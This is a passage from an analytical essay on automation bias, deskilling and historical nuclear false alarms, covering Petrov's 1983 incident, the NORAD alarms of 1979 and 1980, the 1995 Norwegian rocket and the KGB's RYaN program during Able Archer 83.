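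Two other studies found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than counting adenomas. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese center for three years, with the software installed in half of the examination rooms.

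| Unaided detection | Before AI | Afterwards | When doctors did the later unaided examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the AI was removed |
| Japan | Not comparable | No decline | In rooms without AI, while still using it in others |

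Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a modest fall, but hardly for one as large as in Poland. However, AI had not improved those doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may last only while doctors use AI for part of their work. The Japanese result counts against this, because those doctors also worked both with and without AI and their unaided detection did not decline. But ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

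The evidence that AI damages doctors' unaided detection is still weak. Even if the fall in detection in the Polish study was real, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated without the software, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### What a warning crew could lose

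An infrared satellite detects heat, and an analyst has to decide whether the heat comes from a missile. A rocket plume moves along a plausible path, changes in brightness as stages separate, and goes out after a few minutes when the last stage stops burning. Sunlight reflected off clouds depends on the angle between the sun, the cloud and the satellite, and does not climb away from a launch site. Radar measures an object's distance, direction and speed. The object's path shows whether it will stay in orbit or come down, and roughly where.

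Software already filters out background, joins detections into tracks, calculates where an object came from and where it may land, and combines reports from different command centers. Even the displays at a sensor site therefore show processed data, and the public record does not show how much of the underlying signal crews still look at.

Suppose the next system showed only a single verdict combining all the sensor data, such as "attack, 94% confidence". Crews would no longer see whether the satellites and radars agreed or whether the track behaved like a missile, so they would stop practicing those judgments. This might do little harm at first, because officers trained on the older displays would still know what to look for. Their replacements would lack that knowledge, a problem similar to the one Bainbridge feared in industrial plants.

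Losing the skill of reading raw data would weaken crews' best check, which is calling the sensor sites. A call helps only if the people there can see and interpret data that has not passed through a faulty computer.

In the earlier invented example, a satellite alarm during a crisis meant about a 50% chance of attack. Suppose an officer then calls a site, where the staff check their own data and report no missiles. How much that report should reassure the officer depends on the staff's skill. If they would recognize 99% of real attacks, it lowers the chance of attack to about 1%. If they are out of practice and would recognize only 80%, it lowers the chance to about 17%.

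Warning crews have a large advantage over Bainbridge's operators because they assess real launches almost every day. She thought frequent alarms gave operators useful experience. But crews keep that benefit only if they work out for themselves what each launch was, because pressing a button to accept the software's label only gives them practice at agreeing with it.

Routine launches do not give warning crews practice with an attack. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. No published study seems to have measured whether warning crews are losing the ability to read sensor data, so the concern rests mostly on evidence about pilots and doctors.

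There is also a good argument for the fused verdict, because a computer can weigh more data than a person can follow in three minutes. Bainbridge admitted that people cannot check such a machine's decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result is acceptable. Giving a crew every raw signal would not solve this problem, and might hide the one reading that mattered.

### Practice without the machine

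Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice if that was impractical. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) likewise propose scheduled work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also suggest measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, so that a hospital would notice if unaided skill declined.

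The evidence that such practice works is weaker than the argument for it. Pilots in the 747 study who said they sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others in any of the three failures. However, this comparison is between only seven pilots and nine, and it relies on their own accounts of their training. Casner and colleagues suspect that the practice covered a few familiar failures and did not prepare pilots for others. They still recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, and think that fairly simple computer simulators might be enough.

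Switching off the software during a live watch would be a bad idea because the crew could miss a real attack. Having people repeat all of its work has a drawback too. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

Replaying recordings of recent launches in a training room would require fewer resources. Crews would see only the sensor data, write down what they thought it showed, and then compare their answer with the software's and with what the launch turned out to be. This would take some staff time but put no live warning at risk. It would train people to recognize tests, satellite launches and glare, though not an attack, and the scores would show whether skill was falling.

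To address the rarer problem of a faulty system, instructors could inject failures during training by deliberately making the machine give a wrong answer. In the nuclear thesis experiment, participants who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to follow its later false warning. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so they can't show whether it would help people recover from a failure.

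Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In nuclear warning, the worse danger is that a test could set off a real alert, as a simulated attack on a training tape did in 1979 when it reached the live system. Simulated failures therefore belong on separate equipment, even though a crew that knows it is in a simulator will be less surprised by them.

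Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of a fixed response to each known fault. A warning crew, for example, could learn to ask which displays depend on the same computer, then look for evidence that doesn't pass through it.

That strategy needs supporting equipment. Bainbridge liked the idea of wiring the most important readings directly to a display and leaving only the finer detail to software. A warning center could similarly connect each sensor to a plain display, bypassing the computer that combines their data. These displays would cost money and take up space, and crews would have to practice reading them. But they would have exposed the faulty chip in 1980 without a phone call, and they would give an officer something to check the computer's combined assessment against within the three minutes.

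## Why some operators doubted the warning

The officer on duty during the best-known false alarm of the Cold War disbelieved his computer's warning even though he had no working second source to check it against. American crews who faced false alarms in 1979 and 1980 had other sensors to consult.

### Petrov's night

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the station south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov remembered a bright red screen and an alarm "loud enough to raise a dead man from his grave," according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

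Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret. According to a detailed account by the think tank Chatham House, the computer rated its warning's reliability as "3", the highest level. Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, which matched, and then looked for visual confirmation. The satellites carried small extra telescopes that gave operators a second view of the Earth, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), but poor weather prevented a visual check. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said he had thought the odds were 50/50.

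Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated that a line from the satellite on watch to Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, pointed straight at the sun when the alarm sounded. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and new "launches" would have appeared as more clouds caught the light. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep reflected sunlight out. Podvig also blames the software, which could not handle such reflections.

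The accounts conflict on several points. Forden and colleagues write that the satellites took turns watching the American missile fields, so it is unclear how other satellites could have confirmed the launches. They also say that Petrov "took no action", while Chatham House says he reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he suspected an error from the start and did not change his mind when four more launches appeared.

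### How much depended on him

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that an officer who simply trusted the system might have reported an attack, which could have led to worldwide nuclear war. Such a report is plausible, but it would not have led directly to a launch. Petrov reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

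Forden and colleagues think the warnings may also have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled callers asking him for more information. If so, he was advising people who could overrule him.

Those people could have waited for radar. Forden and colleagues put the maximum warning time at about 30 minutes with satellites and 15 with radar, so with perhaps 15 minutes left, the radars would have shown no missiles. Five missiles were also far too few to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. According to Podvig, the system mainly had to detect an attack large enough to do that, and it did not have to detect isolated launches.

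Chatham House warns that if Petrov had reported a real attack, his report could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the launch system for an order. This would have been dangerous because Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack that year. But a launch would have required several more people to make the same mistake, so the popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong.

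Petrov's report of a false alarm is also hard to justify by the threshold rule, under which a warning officer who thinks the odds are even should normally report a possible attack. But it made sense if he expected his superiors to treat any uncertainty as an attack.

### Testing his reasons

Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He expected the United States to fire a huge number at once, and from more than one base. This was good evidence of a false alarm if he was right about American plans. In the invented example used earlier, a satellite alarm in a crisis means about a 50% chance of attack. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but one real attack in 100 begins that way. Seeing five missiles then lowers the chance of attack to about 2%.

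Petrov's reasoning would have failed against a small opening strike. An enemy might first fire a few missiles at the leadership, or explode one warhead at high altitude to disable the radars. If one real attack in four began with a handful of missiles, the chance of attack after seeing five would fall only to 33%, which is far too high to call the alarm false. The reasoning also depends on the kind of computer error. The American faults of 1979 and 1980 each put more than 1,000 missiles on a screen, so by the same reasoning those warnings would have looked real.

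Petrov also distrusted the satellites, which had gone on full duty only in 1982. Podvig reports that only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days, and that 11 of 31 destroyed themselves after losing contact with the ground. But a dead satellite causes missed launches, not false alarms, so most of these failures were poor evidence that an alarm was false. The software problems were more relevant. Petrov's distrust would have made him doubt a true warning just as much.

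Accounts often list the lack of radar confirmation among his reasons. Physics Today notes that radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, so an empty radar screen at the time of the first alarm was not evidence either way. The failed visual check was also uninformative, because operators who cannot see clearly will report no missiles whether or not there are any. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence of a false alarm later, once any missiles would have been within radar range.

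His knowledge of the software gave him a better reason for doubt than the report of only five missiles. His console showed a "3", the highest reliability grade, which made him suspicious because he believed the system could not technically reach that grade under those conditions. An officer without that knowledge would probably have trusted the warning more because of the grade. This technical reason did not depend on assumptions about American strategy, and it could have exposed an error however many missiles the computer reported.

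Petrov also admitted to a gut feeling. He had been debugging the main computer for several weeks, so he may have recognized a malfunction before he could explain it. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, a feeling about the computer deserves more weight than one about how the United States would attack.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The alarm of 9 November 1979 occurred while NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. The National Security Archive calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to use an offline backup system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person or the computer had caused it.

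According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the sensors did not support the warning. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had picked up none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Officers could see this because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computer.

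Brown wrote that they judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, though this may refer to a later, formal assessment. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

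In June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's equipment randomly replaced zeros with 2s in messages to other command posts. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts disbelieved the data within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

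*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) reports that on 3 June the last conference closed about half an hour after the bomber crews' alarm sounded. When the fault returned on 6 June, the conference ended about four minutes after the first false missiles appeared. Practice may explain some of the difference. The crews had also seen a smaller version of the fault on 28 May, so by 3 June they had a recent reason to suspect the computer.

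Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, seems to have had few doubts about one false warning. According to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of the call.

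### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, saw what looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine and reported it. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, so distrusting the equipment would not have helped them.

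Norway had written to Russia and other neighbors on 21 December, giving the launch site, the dates and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. The letter apparently never reached the radar crew. Russia's satellites were monitoring the American missile fields, so they could show that no mass launch was under way there but not whether a submarine had fired.

In 1995, Russian officers considered whether the single rocket might be meant to blind their radars before a larger attack. Petrov's main reason for doubt, that a real first strike would involve many missiles, would therefore not have ruled out an attack, even though relations with the United States were much better than in 1983.

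How the Russians decided that the 1995 Norwegian rocket was harmless is poorly documented. Many accounts say that President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase within minutes. Chatham House notes another version, in which officials staged the briefcase scene the next day to show that Russia's forces were ready. If that is true, nobody asked Yeltsin to decide anything during the alarm. Barrett and colleagues might then have no case from which to estimate how likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm in calm times, because this incident was the only one they used.

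| Alarm | Cause | Independent check | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | Officers at several command posts compared the display with satellites and radars | First doubts within a minute, judged false in six to eight |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD, and command posts consulted sensor data | Minutes to disbelieve it, about 30 to end the alert |
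| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | NORAD consulted the sensors | About four minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Petrov's visual check failed, and radar could help only later | Probably minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | A real research rocket | Norway's letter would have explained it but did not arrive | Unknown |

### Personality, knowledge and evidence

Personality does little to explain why officers doubted the American alarms. Officers at several command posts reached the same conclusion within minutes, and they are unlikely to have all been unusually skeptical. They had working sensors that contradicted the computer, which is strong enough evidence to persuade most people.

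Petrov had no such evidence when the alarm began, so his character and training may have mattered much more. He was an engineer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was sick. Blair, who knew him, thought Petrov had not been "trained and conditioned to respond to warnings by checking boxes". But one case is not enough to tell whether Petrov doubted the computer because he was independent-minded or because he knew how it worked.

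People's expectations of the enemy could make them more likely to doubt a warning or to believe it. Petrov expected an American attack to be enormous, which helped him dismiss a warning of five missiles. The same belief would have made a computer error showing 2,000 missiles more convincing.

All of these people seem to have risked consequences if they made a mistake. Petrov's superiors investigated him, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting the system had flaws. He said in 2004 that if the authorities had decorated him, they would have had to blame the system's designers. In the United States, Brown told Carter that the people involved in the 1979 alarm had acted responsibly, but Blair says the crews in the two major alarms there lost their posts for being slow.

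### Why the known cases can mislead

Every known false alarm of a nuclear attack ended without a launch, so researchers cannot compare these alarms with others in which the crew and the leaders believed the warning and fired. Without that comparison, they cannot tell which kinds of doubt work, and any trait that the successful doubters shared can look like the cause of their success.

Five safe outcomes are also a small sample. If each serious false alarm had a 20% chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through five safely would still be about 33%. At 95% confidence, five safe outcomes rule out only failure rates above 45%. This calculation also assumes that historians would have survived to record any failures.

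Operators do not always doubt an apparent threat, as a case outside nuclear warning shows. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defense forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, after controllers confused it with an American reconnaissance plane. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which might have suggested a civilian aircraft, but nobody on the ground took this as a reason to stop.

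Doubters can be wrong, too. At Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant Tyler also had an innocent explanation for what a new detection system had picked up. He thought the Japanese aircraft were American bombers, which was a more specific explanation than Petrov's. Tyler is remembered only because he was wrong, and Petrov might be remembered the same way if the five missiles had been real.

False alarms that drew little attention are probably missing as well. On 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the American warning system as real data, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). No forces reacted, and few people have heard of either event. If there were many others like them, safety depended on one person's composure less often than the famous alarms suggest.

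People may later give clearer reasons for their decisions than they had at the time. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" almost from the start that the 1979 warning was false, according to the National Security Archive. Brown's report supports their account, describing specific contradictions that officers noticed within a minute. There is no comparable public record from the time for Petrov. He already knew he had been right when he gave interviews, and his memory may have been unreliable, like that of the pilots in Mosier's experiment who remembered cues that had never appeared.

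### What others could copy

The easiest safeguard to copy is a separate way to check the evidence. After 1983, the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite over the Atlantic to view the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once. Before June 1980, NORAD could not see the messages its own computer was sending to other command posts. Afterwards, it installed a display that showed them. It also changed the routine test message, which had included a missile count normally set to zero, so that a wrong digit could no longer look like an attack.

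In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the GAO, Congress's audit agency, judged the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the first failure, but the request was refused for lack of money. The GAO was less hopeful about preventing alarms set off by real objects, because no system can cover every exception. Notice of a planned launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar.

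Some of what Petrov knew can be taught. Engineers can calculate when the sun will line up with a satellite and a missile field, and they could give crews those times. Crews could also learn what the computer's reliability grade is based on and when a high grade should be impossible. Chatham House suggests including people with scientific training in these decisions, though it admits that more points of view could slow a decision that must be made in minutes.

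Blair admired Petrov for not checking boxes, but the American crews did well partly because their procedures required them to compare sources. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists were essential under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that any list could cover every situation. A short checklist whose first step is to find out what the sensors themselves have detected would have exposed the faults of 1979 and 1980. It would not have helped Petrov in the first minutes, because his sensor was the source of the error.

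Luck explains much of the rest. Petrov was filling in for someone else, and the clouds caused five false missile detections rather than hundreds. The American faults were in computers, while the sensors worked properly, and no real launch happened to occur at the same time. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the faults, or if tensions had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. If a real missile had been in the air, a call to the sensor site would have seemed to confirm the attack.

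## The KGB's RYaN computer model and the 1983 war scare

Satellites and radars can detect an attack only once missiles are in the air. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to get earlier warning by collecting signs that Western governments were preparing to attack and having a computer assess them. It called the project RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The computer's assessments depended heavily on what intelligence officers chose to report. Many writers have blamed RYaN for bringing the world close to nuclear war in November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83.

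### What the KGB collected

In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first. This account comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence. Andropov made warning of an attack the KGB's first priority and became the Soviet leader the following year.

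In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London office a standing order to look for NATO preparations for a nuclear attack. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, smuggled the order out in his pocket, according to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky*. His British handler wondered whether Moscow could be so out of touch.

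The Soviet government was particularly worried about the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983. The Soviets calculated that the missile would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. According to the board, it could not reach Moscow from its planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources overestimated its range by about 700 km.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, describes the signs of attack that the KGB wanted to track:

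- **Politics:** unusually full parking lots at government buildings, or officials suddenly leaving dinners and receptions
- **Armed forces:** more maintenance work on nuclear missiles, or protective suits for troops
- **Intelligence:** more Western agents in Eastern Europe, or embassies destroying documents in bulk
- **Civil defense:** large blood drives, or museums moving their treasures to safety
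- **Economy:** large transfers of money to Swiss banks, or the mass slaughter of livestock

These examples come from a KGB catalogue dated November 1984, a year after Able Archer. In 1983 the KGB and its allies were still arguing about what to include, and they did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986.

### A score for Soviet strength

The board also described a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen from the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and its results reportedly went once a month to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee.

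| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, a fixed value |
| 70 | A desirable level for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | The lowest level at which the experts thought it safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model, which was apparently not tied to military plans either.

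A low score could indicate that the Soviet Union was weak, but not that the United States intended to attack it. The score could fall because the American economy had grown or a Soviet harvest had failed, and neither was evidence of American plans. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to strike if it had decisive superiority. However, the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power.

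Soviet leaders did have reason to worry about their weakness. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required. This was a good reason to make the missiles and submarines harder to destroy, but very weak evidence that an attack was coming.

Treating the score as a sign of intent could have made a false alarm much more dangerous. In the earlier invented example, the chance of attack after a satellite alarm in peacetime is about 1%. If a low score had persuaded Soviet leaders that the risk before the alarm was 100 times higher than it was, they would have taken the same alarm to mean about a 50% chance of attack.

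### One computer or two?

The score may have had nothing to do with RYaN. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, suggests that the model belonged to the Soviet Defense Ministry and that Gordievsky and then the Americans confused it with the computer system the KGB wanted for RYaN. The model measured the balance of power, whereas RYaN was supposed to detect unusual activity. An anonymous official interviewed in 1990 also placed the model in the Defense Ministry, while RYaN's computers were at the KGB.

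Colom Piella also argues that RYaN started years after the model, but this point is weak because he traces both to 1979. He acknowledges that the surviving files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, cannot confirm his theory. The theory is plausible, and if it is right, a report of a blood drive in London never changed the score.

The evidence that RYaN's own computer system was unfinished in 1983 is much stronger. In August 1984 a KGB general named Shapkin visited East Berlin to discuss the project. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, records him saying that the list of signs still needed revision. The KGB had set up a division to run RYaN only the month before, with 50 of the project's 300 posts. Nine months after Able Archer, computer evaluation of its officers' reports was still a subject for future talks.

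### How the reports fed on themselves

RYaN did not need a working computer to mislead headquarters. The board describes a cycle in which fear in Moscow produced more reports, and the reports then increased the fear:

1. Headquarters told officers abroad to look for signs of an attack.
2. The London officers who worked on RYaN did not believe that an attack was close, but they sent in whatever matched the request.
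3. They usually left out the context and the exact source, a loss that can also occur when software writes the report.
4. Headquarters added the reports to its database, where they seemed to confirm its fears.
5. It praised the officers and asked for more.

In March 1984, for example, the London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise. The information had come from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When London reported a local appeal for blood donors, headquarters called the report especially interesting.

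These examples date from four months after Able Archer, and much of the detail about London probably comes from Gordievsky. The cycle was also irregular, since the London office often failed to send its fortnightly report and Moscow had to remind it.

Bayes' rule shows why such reports were weak evidence. Suppose an officer who is not looking hard would notice a blood drive in 80% of peacetime months and in 95% of months before an attack (both figures are invented). One report then multiplies the odds of attack by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If headquarters received 30 reports of equally weak signs and treated them as independent, it would multiply the odds by about 170. But if officers under pressure kept looking until they found something, they would send nearly as many reports in peacetime as before an attack. The 30 reports would then be almost no evidence of an attack, because their number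 would depend on how hard Moscow pressed for them.

The KGB understood part of this problem. According to Wolf, Shapkin warned against being deceived by a large number of signs and wanted to list only signs an attacker could not avoid producing. Officers abroad received instructions based on the list instead of the list itself, partly to discourage boilerplate reports. Shapkin also pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might not produce all the signs. RYaN could therefore have missed a real attack as well as raised a false alarm.

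### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. According to Miles, its script began with a Soviet invasion of West Germany, supported by chemical weapons. In the script, NATO responded with a few nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe and then, when these failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack.

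In the 1983 exercise, NATO tested new procedures for releasing the weapons, and its messages took the forces through every stage of alert, from normal readiness upward. Earlier exercises had kept them at general alert throughout. The board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. However, the White House had kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

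The Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83 was larger than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Soviet air force stopped nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November except for intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during previous Able Archers. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to check for signs of an attack. But American intelligence saw no large-scale preparation for war.

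Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw that Soviet forces had raised their alert and decided that American forces should not do the same. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that Moscow might fear an attack, and the full extent of the Soviet alert became clear only two weeks after the exercise.

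### The American reassessment

In May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies told President Reagan that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda meant mainly to discredit American policies and stir up public pressure for peace. Reagan was less sure. After reading a more worrying summary from the CIA director that June, he wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", according to the National Security Archive.

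Perroots complained about the official view when he retired in 1989, which led to the advisory board's review. The board's staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The board concluded that the fear had been real for at least some Soviet leaders, and that in 1983 the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It was more cautious about Able Archer itself, writing that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

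The board mainly criticized the analysts' method. They had reached a single confident conclusion while admitting that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions. When they had no information about a military unit, they apparently assumed that it had not raised its readiness, much as an operator might assume that a blank screen means there is no threat.

Instead, the board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and describe the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. It accepted that a reasonable analyst in 1984 might have thought propaganda a more likely explanation than fear. But wrongly dismissing Soviet fear could have led the United States to hold more provocative exercises, so even a fairly small chance that the fear was real deserved attention. The same reasoning is behind the threshold rule for a launch, and it is good advice whatever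 Soviet leaders thought.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

The National Security Archive, which spent 12 years getting the board's report released, says the report shows the war scare was real. Nate Jones, a researcher at the Archive, has argued that Moscow feared Able Archer might be an actual attack. Miles disagrees, citing East German and Czechoslovak files and interviews with former Soviet officials. The two sides interpret much of the same evidence differently.

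| Evidence | Reasons to see fear | Miles's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at air bases | The board thinks some units were preparing to strike first or hit back | Both sides usually responded to big exercises, and NATO had just held a large series of them |
| End of the alert | The board puts it at around 11 November, when the exercise ended | It ended on 9 November, just as the script turned to nuclear weapons |
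| Telegram of 8 or 9 November | Moscow asked for signs of an attack | Nobody has found a copy, and Gordievsky may have misread it |
| The Politburo | Andropov was very ill, and only a few members discussed security | It met on 15 and 24 November and did not discuss the exercise |

The date the alert ended is especially important because Soviet commanders who thought the exercise might hide a nuclear strike would probably not have relaxed on the day the simulated strikes began. The two accounts differ by two days on when the alert ended.

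Miles has the better evidence about the top leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was close to Andropov, said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner in September, so it would presumably also have met about a possible nuclear attack. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and their best spy at NATO reported no preparations for war. Six weeks earlier, the General Staff had also readily accepted Petrov's report of a false alarm, which would be surprising if it constantly expected an attack.

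Still, most of the relevant Soviet archives remain closed, and allied governments might not have known what the Kremlin's inner circle was thinking. Former Soviet generals may not want to admit that they panicked over an exercise, just as Gordievsky had a reason to make his information seem important. Andropov's own statements varied. Two months after his alarming speech in 1981, he told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

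Soviet leaders could have feared American intentions in general without believing that Able Archer was an attack. The National Security Archive similarly argues that Soviet talk of war was both bluster and real fear. A deliberate Soviet first strike that November therefore seems unlikely. But the board also worried about a mistake, such as faulty intelligence or a badly timed coincidence while nuclear-armed aircraft were on alert, and evidence that the Politburo was calm does much less to rule that out.

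### What influence the model had

Nobody has documented a decision that Soviet leaders made because of the score or RYaN. The board called the score's effect on the Politburo "not clear". It guessed that the leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, would find a numerical model convincing.

There is more direct evidence of doubt. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for missiles, and argued that Soviet leaders should be just as wary of their own scientists' systems. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Even Gordievsky wrote that intelligence professionals on the Soviet side did not take it seriously.

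RYaN is therefore a poor example of automation bias, because there is no record of a leader trusting its output too much. It is better evidence of how data can be distorted before a computer assesses them. Officers reported information because their superiors had asked for it, even when they did not find it alarming themselves, and a better computer would not have corrected that.

The reporting also continued after the fear had faded. By early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously, according to the board, and a senior officer in Moscow answered a question about RYaN with a swear word. But Colom Piella found monthly Stasi reports on the signs of attack dated as late as April 1989, and the KGB did not cancel the project until November 1991.

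## Whether machine-learning assessments are harder to question than sensor displays

Software that combines sensor data into a single assessment can lose the source and context of each piece, as the KGB's reports did, which makes the result hard to check. The concern is greatest with machine learning, because even the engineers who train a system often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

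No public source describes a nuclear warning center that uses a machine-learning system to estimate the probability of an attack. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The closest thing to a public specification is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a September 2026 request to software companies from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. It covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear warning specifically. The software would have to combine data from many sources, show new data within five seconds and attach a confidence score to each alert.

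### The same false attack on two screens

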